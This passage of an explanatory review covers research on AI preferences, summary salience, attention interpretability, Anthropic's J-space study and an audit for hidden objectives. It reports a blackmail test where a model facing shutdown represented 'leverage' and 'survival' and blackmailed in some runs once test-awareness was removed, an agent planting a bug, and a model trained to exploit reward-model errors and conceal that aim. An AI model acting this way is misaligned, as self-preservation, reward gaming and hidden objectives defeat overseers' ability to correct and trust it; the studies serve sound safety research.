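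The vector might instead represent what the prompt calls for. Such a vector would also reverse under the evil prompt, which calls for harmful tasks. Gilg and colleagues reply that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, and that steering can make the evil persona choose a harmless task against its instructions. Steering still worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message. In the tests with conflicting preferences, the vector followed the model's choices even though the prompt did not specify how to weigh cheese against maths.

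Instruction-following could also explain the steering result. If the vector marks a task as the one the prompt asks for, adding it to a harmless task would make that task seem to be what the prompt requested, and the evil persona would choose it for that reason. The conflicting preferences are better evidence, although each still came from the prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following, or the possibility that the vector makes a task more salient. A prompt could separate liking from compliance by describing a character who hates maths but telling it to choose maths today. Activation along the vector for the maths task should then fall if the vector tracks liking and rise if it tracks compliance.

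### Emotion and choice

If a model represents some tasks as good, the same machinery might represent pleasant and unpleasant states. Researchers call how pleasant or unpleasant a state is its valence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that earlier work at Anthropic identified representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict and influence its preferences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, a follow-up to Mazeika's study, used several independent measures of what models treat as good or bad for them, and these measures agreed more closely in larger models. It also found a zero point separating good experiences from bad ones, which forced choices alone cannot identify.

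Berg and Kaiser tested whether valence alone can produce a preference. They built a valence vector from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then had a model write several descriptions of its experience in each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered it towards a pleasant or unpleasant state while it wrote about one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The model tended to choose a zone paired with positive steering and avoid one paired with negative steering.

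The steering also changed what the model wrote, so the model might have been responding to its own cheerful or gloomy descriptions. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then steered it only while it reread the text about one zone and stored the resulting activations, which it reuses when it answers. The text was identical in every condition, but the stored activations still shifted the choice, and stronger steering shifted it further.

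This hidden effect was robust in five of seven models. It was almost absent in a version of OLMo-2-32B trained only to predict text, and it emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and the model's predictions about a person who had never been to either zone shifted just as much. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the valence as a property of the zone rather than as a record of its own feelings there. Gemma-3-27B, whose task choices the preference vector controlled so completely, was one of the two models without a robust hidden effect.

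## What language models keep when they shorten a text

The preference vector ranks whole tasks, but a language model also treats some of the material within a task as more important than the rest. A model that has only ten words to summarise a medical trial must leave most of it out. The information it keeps is evidence of salience, and researchers can collect this evidence without seeing the model's activations.

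### Summaries at five lengths

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise the same document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less space drops the least important information first, so they treated what remained in the shortest summary as the most salient.

To track what survives, they compiled questions that most documents of a given kind answer. A language model answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single claims. The score of a summary s on a question t is

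f(t, s) = (1/n) Σ e(a, s),

where n is the number of claims in the full answer, the sum runs over those claims, and e(a, s) is 1 if claim a follows from the summary and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 120 adults with insomnia took either a new pill or a placebo for eight weeks. Those on the pill slept 40 minutes longer a night, and nine of them had headaches. A ten-word summary might be "New pill helps people with insomnia sleep longer, trial finds." A twenty-word summary might be "A new pill helped adults with insomnia sleep 40 minutes longer than a placebo did, though some users had headaches." A fifty-word summary could include all the details, such as the number of participants and the length of the trial.

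| Question | Claims in the full answer | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What condition did the trial treat? | Insomnia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What was the main result? | Longer sleep; 40 minutes | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Were there side effects? | Headaches; nine people | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| How was the trial designed? | 120 adults; placebo; eight weeks | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |

By this measure, the condition is the most salient and the design the least. But naming the condition, "insomnia", takes one word and describing the design takes several, so a model that kept as many answers as possible would keep the condition first even if it treated both as equally important.

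Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. They chose unusual summarising tasks so that the models would have seen few ready-made summaries in training.

Even ten-word summaries of the medical trials covered the study's focus and the condition treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency in the abstracts did not explain this difference. For example, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

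The researchers also measured how closely summaries agreed on which claims to include, on a scale where 1 means identical choices and about 0 means chance agreement. Repeated summaries by the same model scored about 0.80 on the medical trials and 0.75 on the other texts. Different models made broadly compatible choices, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more than unrelated ones. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

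### Asking models and experts what matters

Trienes and colleagues then asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and had 18 experts do the same. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The baseline used random summaries and random ratings.

| What they compared | Random baseline | Average | Best model |
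|---|---|---|---|
| A model's repeated summaries | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A model's repeated ratings | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| A model's ratings and its summaries | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Models' ratings and experts' ratings | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Models' summaries and experts' ratings | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The agreement on single claims is better evidence that models choose consistently than the 0.98 is, because even random summaries score 0.92. Averaging over many documents makes almost any ranking stable, and documents probably devote more text to some questions than to others.

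The models' summaries matched the experts' ratings barely better than random summaries did. Three physicians, for instance, all gave statistical results the top score of 5, while the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. But the experts also disagreed with one another. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. The experts only rated questions, and if they had written summaries, those might also have departed from their ratings.

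Trienes and colleagues conclude that models cannot access their own notion of salience through introspection. The models' ratings did predict their summaries poorly, but the prompt told each model to act as a research expert and imagine writing a summary. A model could answer by describing what good summaries contain, without trying to predict its own. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, which leave out little from medical abstracts that average 290 words. A more direct test would ask a model which questions its own ten-word summary will answer.

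### Emphasis in answers to contested questions

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied the same idea to questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The model has no document to shorten, so it must select from arguments it learned in training. A response can mention both sides and still favour one by giving it more space, putting it first or dismissing the other. The researchers call this distribution of emphasis "argument salience".

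The study used 28 topics and 243 key points, split almost evenly between the two sides. A professional debater wrote the key points. Eight models answered one question per topic five times under each of six length conditions, from 50 words to no limit, which produced 6,645 responses after refusals were excluded. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified whether each response asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators slightly more than the annotators' labels agreed with each other.

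Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call a key point "core" for a model if at least half of the model's responses stated it at each of the four shortest limits, from 50 to 200 words. Between 13.4% and 22.2% of key points were core, depending on the model, and between a quarter and a third never appeared at those lengths. Even at a 1,000-word limit, no model stated more than 58.4% of the key points on average. The models with fewer core points were mostly those whose answers varied more from run to run, so the researchers treat the number of core points as a sign of stability rather than selectiveness.

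They also labelled the sides of most topics as socially libertarian or authoritarian, or as economically left or right. All eight models gave higher priority and more space to libertarian and left-wing arguments. On a scale where 0 means balance, the average tilt in priority was 0.30 towards libertarian arguments and 0.18 towards left-wing ones. The list of key points is slightly uneven, so treating every point alike would have produced 0.04 and 0.06. In simple coverage, one model, Grok 4, fell just below that baseline on the economic axis. Responses opened with a libertarian argument 62.5% of the time and a left-wing one 57.3% of the time.

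These figures measure emphasis, and the researchers say the figures do not show whether the emphasised arguments are sound. A model might stress an argument because it is strong, because it was common in the training text, or because training favoured that side. The economic results are also based on only nine topics.

### How post-training changes the topics

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked for the effect of training by comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave models from eight open families 64 versions of a request to describe, in a sentence, the best solution to climate change, and collected 50 answers to each version. They then sorted keywords from the answers into 48 topics and estimated the shift in each topic with

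log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β + γ + δ,

where p is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, α is the starting level in small models before post-training, and β is the shift in the later models. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between model families and between wordings of the request.

Renewable energy gained the most. For large post-trained models, β was 3.8, which multiplies the odds of the topic appearing by about 45 (e^3.8). Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic about 45 times more likely to appear, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If 20% of answers had mentioned renewable energy before, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 11.2 and the probability to 92%, which is less than five times as high. The starting point is a small model, so the comparison also combines the effects of post-training and size.

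Socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common after post-training. However, four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the smaller post-trained models did. Asking those four models to brainstorm first restored a little variety. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closer to the original spread of topics. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-trained models favoured universal basic income and retraining workers over reforms affecting landlords and pensions.

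Post-trained models also wrote more concise answers, which leave less room for secondary topics. This could explain some of the losses, but brevity alone would not make renewable energy a more common topic.

### What an attention weight measures

Researchers who want to find salience inside a transformer have an obvious place to look. For each token, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j, which is either an earlier token or i itself, is

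αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d),

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can attend to. If three tokens have scores qᵢ · kⱼ / √d of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the value vectors vⱼ in these proportions, giving Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

An attention weight is only one step in computing the output, so it may not show how important a word is. The weights resemble measures of importance because they are never negative, add up to 1, and can be used to colour the words of a text, much like the saliency maps for game agents. Those maps, however, are made by measuring how much the output changes when the input changes.

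### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and were then common in language research. One network classified a film review as negative and gave a high weight to the word "waste". They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

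Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to the word, and how much the output changed without it. Across their tasks, the average correlation between attention and this sensitivity ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. In simple networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suggest that in a recurrent network, the activation at each word already contains information from other words. The activation at "was" may therefore carry some of the meaning of "waste".

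In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. They also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights does not make the first meaningless. They accepted the evidence of weak correlations.

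"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested networks that were forced to weight every word equally. This hardly lowered performance on two news-sorting tasks, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything. The paper then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, though the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, the paper tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights did better than the alternatives on three of four tasks and tied on the other.

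Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. Attention may give a plausible account of a prediction, but researchers should be cautious about treating it as a faithful account of how the network reached that prediction, because different attention weights can produce similar results.

### Attention in current models

Raw attention weights are even harder to interpret in transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of attention heads, although it carries little information. A head's weights must add up to 1, so when a head has no useful information to contribute, it can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is small.

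Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure the share of a head's output that each token supplies:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ),

where oᵢ is the output, vⱼ is the value vector after the head's final multiplication, ‖ ‖ is a vector's length, and the cosine shows whether the two vectors point the same way. Suppose a first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of (0.1, 0), and a second has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of (0, 5). The output is (0.09, 0.5), and the second token supplies 97% of it. When the researchers deleted tokens' value vectors in four language models, these contributions predicted the damage better than three other measures, and raw attention did worst. They had left the low-information tokens with high attention out of this test, so those tokens were not the only problem.

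Tokens that receive high attention but carry little meaning can still affect a model's output. In most of the image-reading models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), such tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's magnitude. In Google's Gemma-4, however, tokens with the same attention pattern contributed substantially.

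In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly increased the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Two models did not improve, one may have got worse, and a fourth showed mixed effects that cancelled out. Adding commas between clauses did improve predictions, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model computes at them, not because of the attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, and some of the null results concern longer ones.

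Attention can still be useful if researchers calibrate it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) agrees that averaging weights across heads is unreliable. The researchers deleted parts of the input, measured the effects, and used them to learn how much each head's weights should count. Their method identified influential tokens about as well as methods that require many deletions for every text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation of which laws a model applies to a case, but also tests what happens when the most-attended sentences are missing. Both sides of the old dispute over attention now have reason to treat it as evidence that needs testing by intervention.

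### From selection to internal states

The studies of summaries, arguments and topics did not examine activations. A model that consistently makes the same selections must have some stable basis for them, but it doesn't have to store a number for each claim's importance. It could follow habits learned from human writing, such as naming the subject first and leaving out the method. The Sokoban network similarly had no separate channel for its final goal, which was implicit in how it built routes.

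A probe could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could record a model's activations while it reads a document, before it learns the length limit, and train the probe to predict which claims the model will keep when it shortens the document to ten words. The probe would have to succeed on claims of equal length and in unfamiliar kinds of document, where simple habits would help less. If steering the model along the probe's direction then made it keep a minor claim, the model would probably be using a representation of importance.

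Even that representation need not be evaluative. A ten-word summary of an earthquake report will probably include the number of deaths, but this isn't evidence that the model prefers more deaths or fewer. The poor ratings of importance also don't show that models are unable to report anything about their internal states, because a model might be able to name a concept it is using without knowing how it ranks one claim against another.

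## The concepts a language model holds ready to report

A language model can name a concept it is using only if its later layers can turn that concept into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched for such concepts in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They found a small, changing set of concepts that the models can report, keep active when told to, and reason with. Most of the models' processing happens outside this set.

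The study is based on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain's many specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind or apply it to a new problem. A fluent typist, for example, can usually say what a sentence was about, but not which finger pressed each key. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering this workspace. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether Claude has something that works like a workspace, and take no position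 on whether it has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed table, W, which has one row per token. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers would add nothing. This often works in late layers but tends to produce gibberish in early layers, because they encode information differently.

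The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the remaining layers would do. A tiny change to the activation at one token alters the final residual stream at that token and, through attention, at later ones. The researchers measured these effects on 1,000 prompts and averaged them for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at token t′, and E is the average over prompts and over both positions. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one. The lens then ranks the vocabulary by

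W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ),

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before W. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Suppose an activation is (2, 1), the row of W for "been" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "been" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 1. If J_ℓ has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), it turns the activation into (0.5, 2.1), so "spider" now scores higher than "been". The dot product of the original activation with (0.9, 0.3) is also 2.1, so (0.9, 0.3) is the J-lens vector for "spider" at this layer.

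The average includes later tokens because models often retrieve facts before they need them. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at once, although the next word will probably be something else. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context, leaving the model's general disposition to say a word, now or later, when a given pattern is active.

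### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Each layer has one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary, so there are more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. Together they can usually reproduce any activation, and in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as all the points that have the form

c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0,

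where the v's are any k J-lens vectors from the layer and k is usually no more than 25.

An ordinary subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its points, but the J-space often doesn't. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) together span a plane, but the nonnegative multiples of each vector alone form only three rays from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on these rays, but their sum, (1, 1), does not. Combining more vectors at once turns the rays into cones, and the J-space is the union of these cones. Despite its name, it is a set of patterns in the residual stream, not a separate compartment of the network.

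In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. They explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random vectors would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the study, cautions that this percentage is not a share of the model's dimensions or information.

### Swapping one concept for another

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations without changing anything else, the model answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had built the lens from effects on the model's words.

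Unspoken steps in reasoning are a harder test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept to find the answer, and that the swaps didn't work merely because the "spider" vector contained a trace of "8".

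Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors without the lens by averaging activations from suitable prompts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and used each part for swaps. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance in the verbal-report test and roughly 10% to 15% in the reasoning test.

| What they swapped | Report: new concept among the top five answers | Reasoning: answer matches the new concept |
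|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder worked mostly by bringing the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, though, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

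### Holding a concept on instruction

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

These examples are better evidence of silent processing than of control, because merely mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt had almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant pushed the concept well below the level produced by mentioning it, which is better evidence of control. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

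### Fluent speech without the J-space

The researchers suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

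Most ordinary text prediction survived too, and the model stayed fluent. The method partly protected fluency, because it spared any word that was already among the model's ten most likely next tokens. A more specific experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. It could have taken the language from the passage itself, where the activations were unaltered, but it could have done the same when naming the author.

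Some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it to be there. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in the right place even though the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer.

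### Limited capacity as selection

These results are relevant to a model's priorities because they distinguish what it processes from what it makes available for deliberate use. A concept in the J-space is salient because it can influence many later computations. The perceptron components in the middle layers also amplify the J-lens vectors for these concepts up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

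The J-space also has limited room. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. But when the list was of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached, so the J-space seemed to hold the category rather than a memory of each word. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

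Demanding tasks compete for this capacity. The model could keep two concepts active at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But it rarely kept both a concept and the answer to a sum active at the same token, and when the concept was added, the answer appeared anywhere in its response 72% of the time, down from 95%.

Which concepts enter the J-space depends partly on the task. The model correctly continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the model was asked when the story took place. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the mechanism controlling entry is unknown. If processes outside the J-space determine what a model keeps in a summary, that could help explain why models' ratings of importance predicted their own summaries so poorly.

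### The assistant's reactions while reading

Post-training changes what enters the J-space. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain has gone. Before the end of the user's sentence, the lens on the post-trained model showed "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. On the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

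In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also tended to rank higher in the post-trained model than in the base model while the models were still processing the message. Both models' answers expressed sympathy, so they differed mainly in when the reaction appeared. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the base model already has a workspace, and that post-training gives it the assistant's point of view. They used small sets of prompts designed to provoke particular reactions.

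### Training what a model holds in mind

If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to put into words, teaching it what to say about a situation could change how it acts there. The researchers tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They let Haiku 4.5 work partway through each of 10,000 tasks, then interrupted it with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to give the same answer without the principles in its prompt. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

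The researchers tested the result without asking the model to reflect. In one test, the model summarised work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. Another language model graded dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

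| Test | Before training | After training | Before, words removed | After, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the words undid nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. This is good evidence that training worked by changing which concepts the model held ready to report. The evidence from the deceptive roles is weaker, because removing the words also made the untrained model more dishonest. Part of the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may therefore be unrelated to the training.

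### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows "blackmail" as "black", for example, and a reader has to guess the rest. An extended lens covers about 12,700 whole words, but it sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps before it. Even a perfect list of words would omit how they fit together, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts.

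The lens also shows little of use in roughly the first third of the network, either because the model has nothing ready to report there or because the method fails in those layers. Nanda replicated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. He expects the lens to miss concepts and to produce many false positives, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them.

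The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who is more critical, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that a workspace theory reduced to reportability would be scientifically trivial. This objection is somewhat convincing for the experiments on verbal report, but less so for the swaps in reasoning and the ablations, whose results did not follow automatically from how the researchers built the lens. According to *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, Hoel also found no clear division into input, workspace and output layers when he applied Anthropic's code to open models, so the boundaries of the workspace may differ between models.

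Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research, but list several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way they call ignition, and the draft they first read included no test of this. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers mostly settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the J-space shares its units with the rest of the network, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to have specialised neurons with long connections. Claude lacks the brain's self-sustaining loops of activity, a body and a lasting memory of events. These differences matter for whether Claude is conscious, but they don't affect the evidence that the J-space selects some concepts for wider use.

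### Held in mind, valued or pursued

A concept can be in the J-space without the model valuing or pursuing it. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with the beginning of "blackmail". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The words may have reflected an option the model considered and rejected, or simply what the emails were about. As Chalmers observed about war, the same concept is active whether a system is describing something or planning it.

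The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in this test. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, though it still refused in most. Recognizing the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, so one concept in the J-space can evidently influence whether a model acts on another.

Some words in the J-space express an evaluation. The researchers found pairs of outcomes where the model clearly preferred one, then wrote the opening of its answer so that it chose the less preferred one. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they had written in the preferred choice. The model still went on to argue for the less preferred option in 88% of cases. If "BUT" marks an objection, as the researchers suggest, the model usually represented the objection without acting on it.

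Gilg and colleagues used a preference vector to control Gemma's choices between tasks. Splitting this vector into a J-space part and a remainder, like the concept vectors, would help to show how valuing relates to the J-space. If only the J-space part changed the choices, Gemma's preferences would depend on concepts it holds ready to report. If the remainder also changed them while the J-space part was held fixed, Gemma could prefer one task to another without having that preference available to report.

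In other cases, the contents of the J-space guide what a model pursues. After a model's choice between A and B turned out well or badly, the lens showed "repeat" or "switch", and swapping these concepts reversed the next choice. The lens also showed words related to a hidden objective that researchers had trained into another model. But Sonnet 4.5 kept its lines to the right width with no numbers in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic with enough training.

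## Finding an objective hidden in a language model by training

The researchers who studied the maze-solving mouse inferred its goal from its behaviour and activations, and had no independent record to check their answer against. If researchers deliberately train an objective into a model, they can check the answers of people who look for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives this as Anthropic's reason for training a secret objective into a model and asking four teams to investigate.

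Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in full in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They say a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including some it did not encounter in training. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally. They call the objective hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

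### Pleasing the scorer

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about these mistakes could aim to exploit them, even if it has also learned that users would dislike the result. Marks and colleagues call this aim reward-model sycophancy and trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have it.

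The researchers could not teach the model to pursue high scores through rewards alone, because training reinforces behaviour whatever the reason for it. A model rewarded for putting chocolate in recipes may be pursuing high scores, or it may just have learned to add chocolate. The researchers therefore began by teaching the model about the reward models that give the scores. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python, and penalising advice to see a doctor. A language model then wrote abstracts, memos, chat logs and blog posts about these errors and a fictitious Oxford study that had discovered them.

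Training on these documents taught the model about the supposed errors but barely changed how often it exploited them. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving the other five out of this stage. One of the 47 served to hide the objective. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. The researchers also trained the model to withstand questions designed to expose the objective, because an earlier version sometimes revealed it.

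During this stage, the model also began to exploit the five errors it had never practised. A second test used errors that were not in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour code blocks, the boxes used to display computer code. It then answered a question about a different article, on solar panels, and put part of its answer in a needless code block. To check that the model hadn't simply become suggestible, the researchers attributed similar preferences to four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. The trained model adopted the preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups, while the original Haiku and the version trained only on the documents showed almost no difference.

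These tests are meant to separate two motives that usually produce the same behaviour. A student may write long introductions out of habit because one examiner liked them, or because she wants to write whatever examiners like. We can tell which only when she learns of a new preference. The model's response to new preferences resembled that of a student with the second motive. The response also depended on what the model had learned about the scorers, since versions trained without the documents were much less likely to exploit errors they had not been trained to exploit.

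### The blind audit

The four teams knew nothing about the model's training or its objective. They had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of its odd behaviours, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to known errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | What it could use | How it found the objective | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
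|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | Over 14 | Over 70 |

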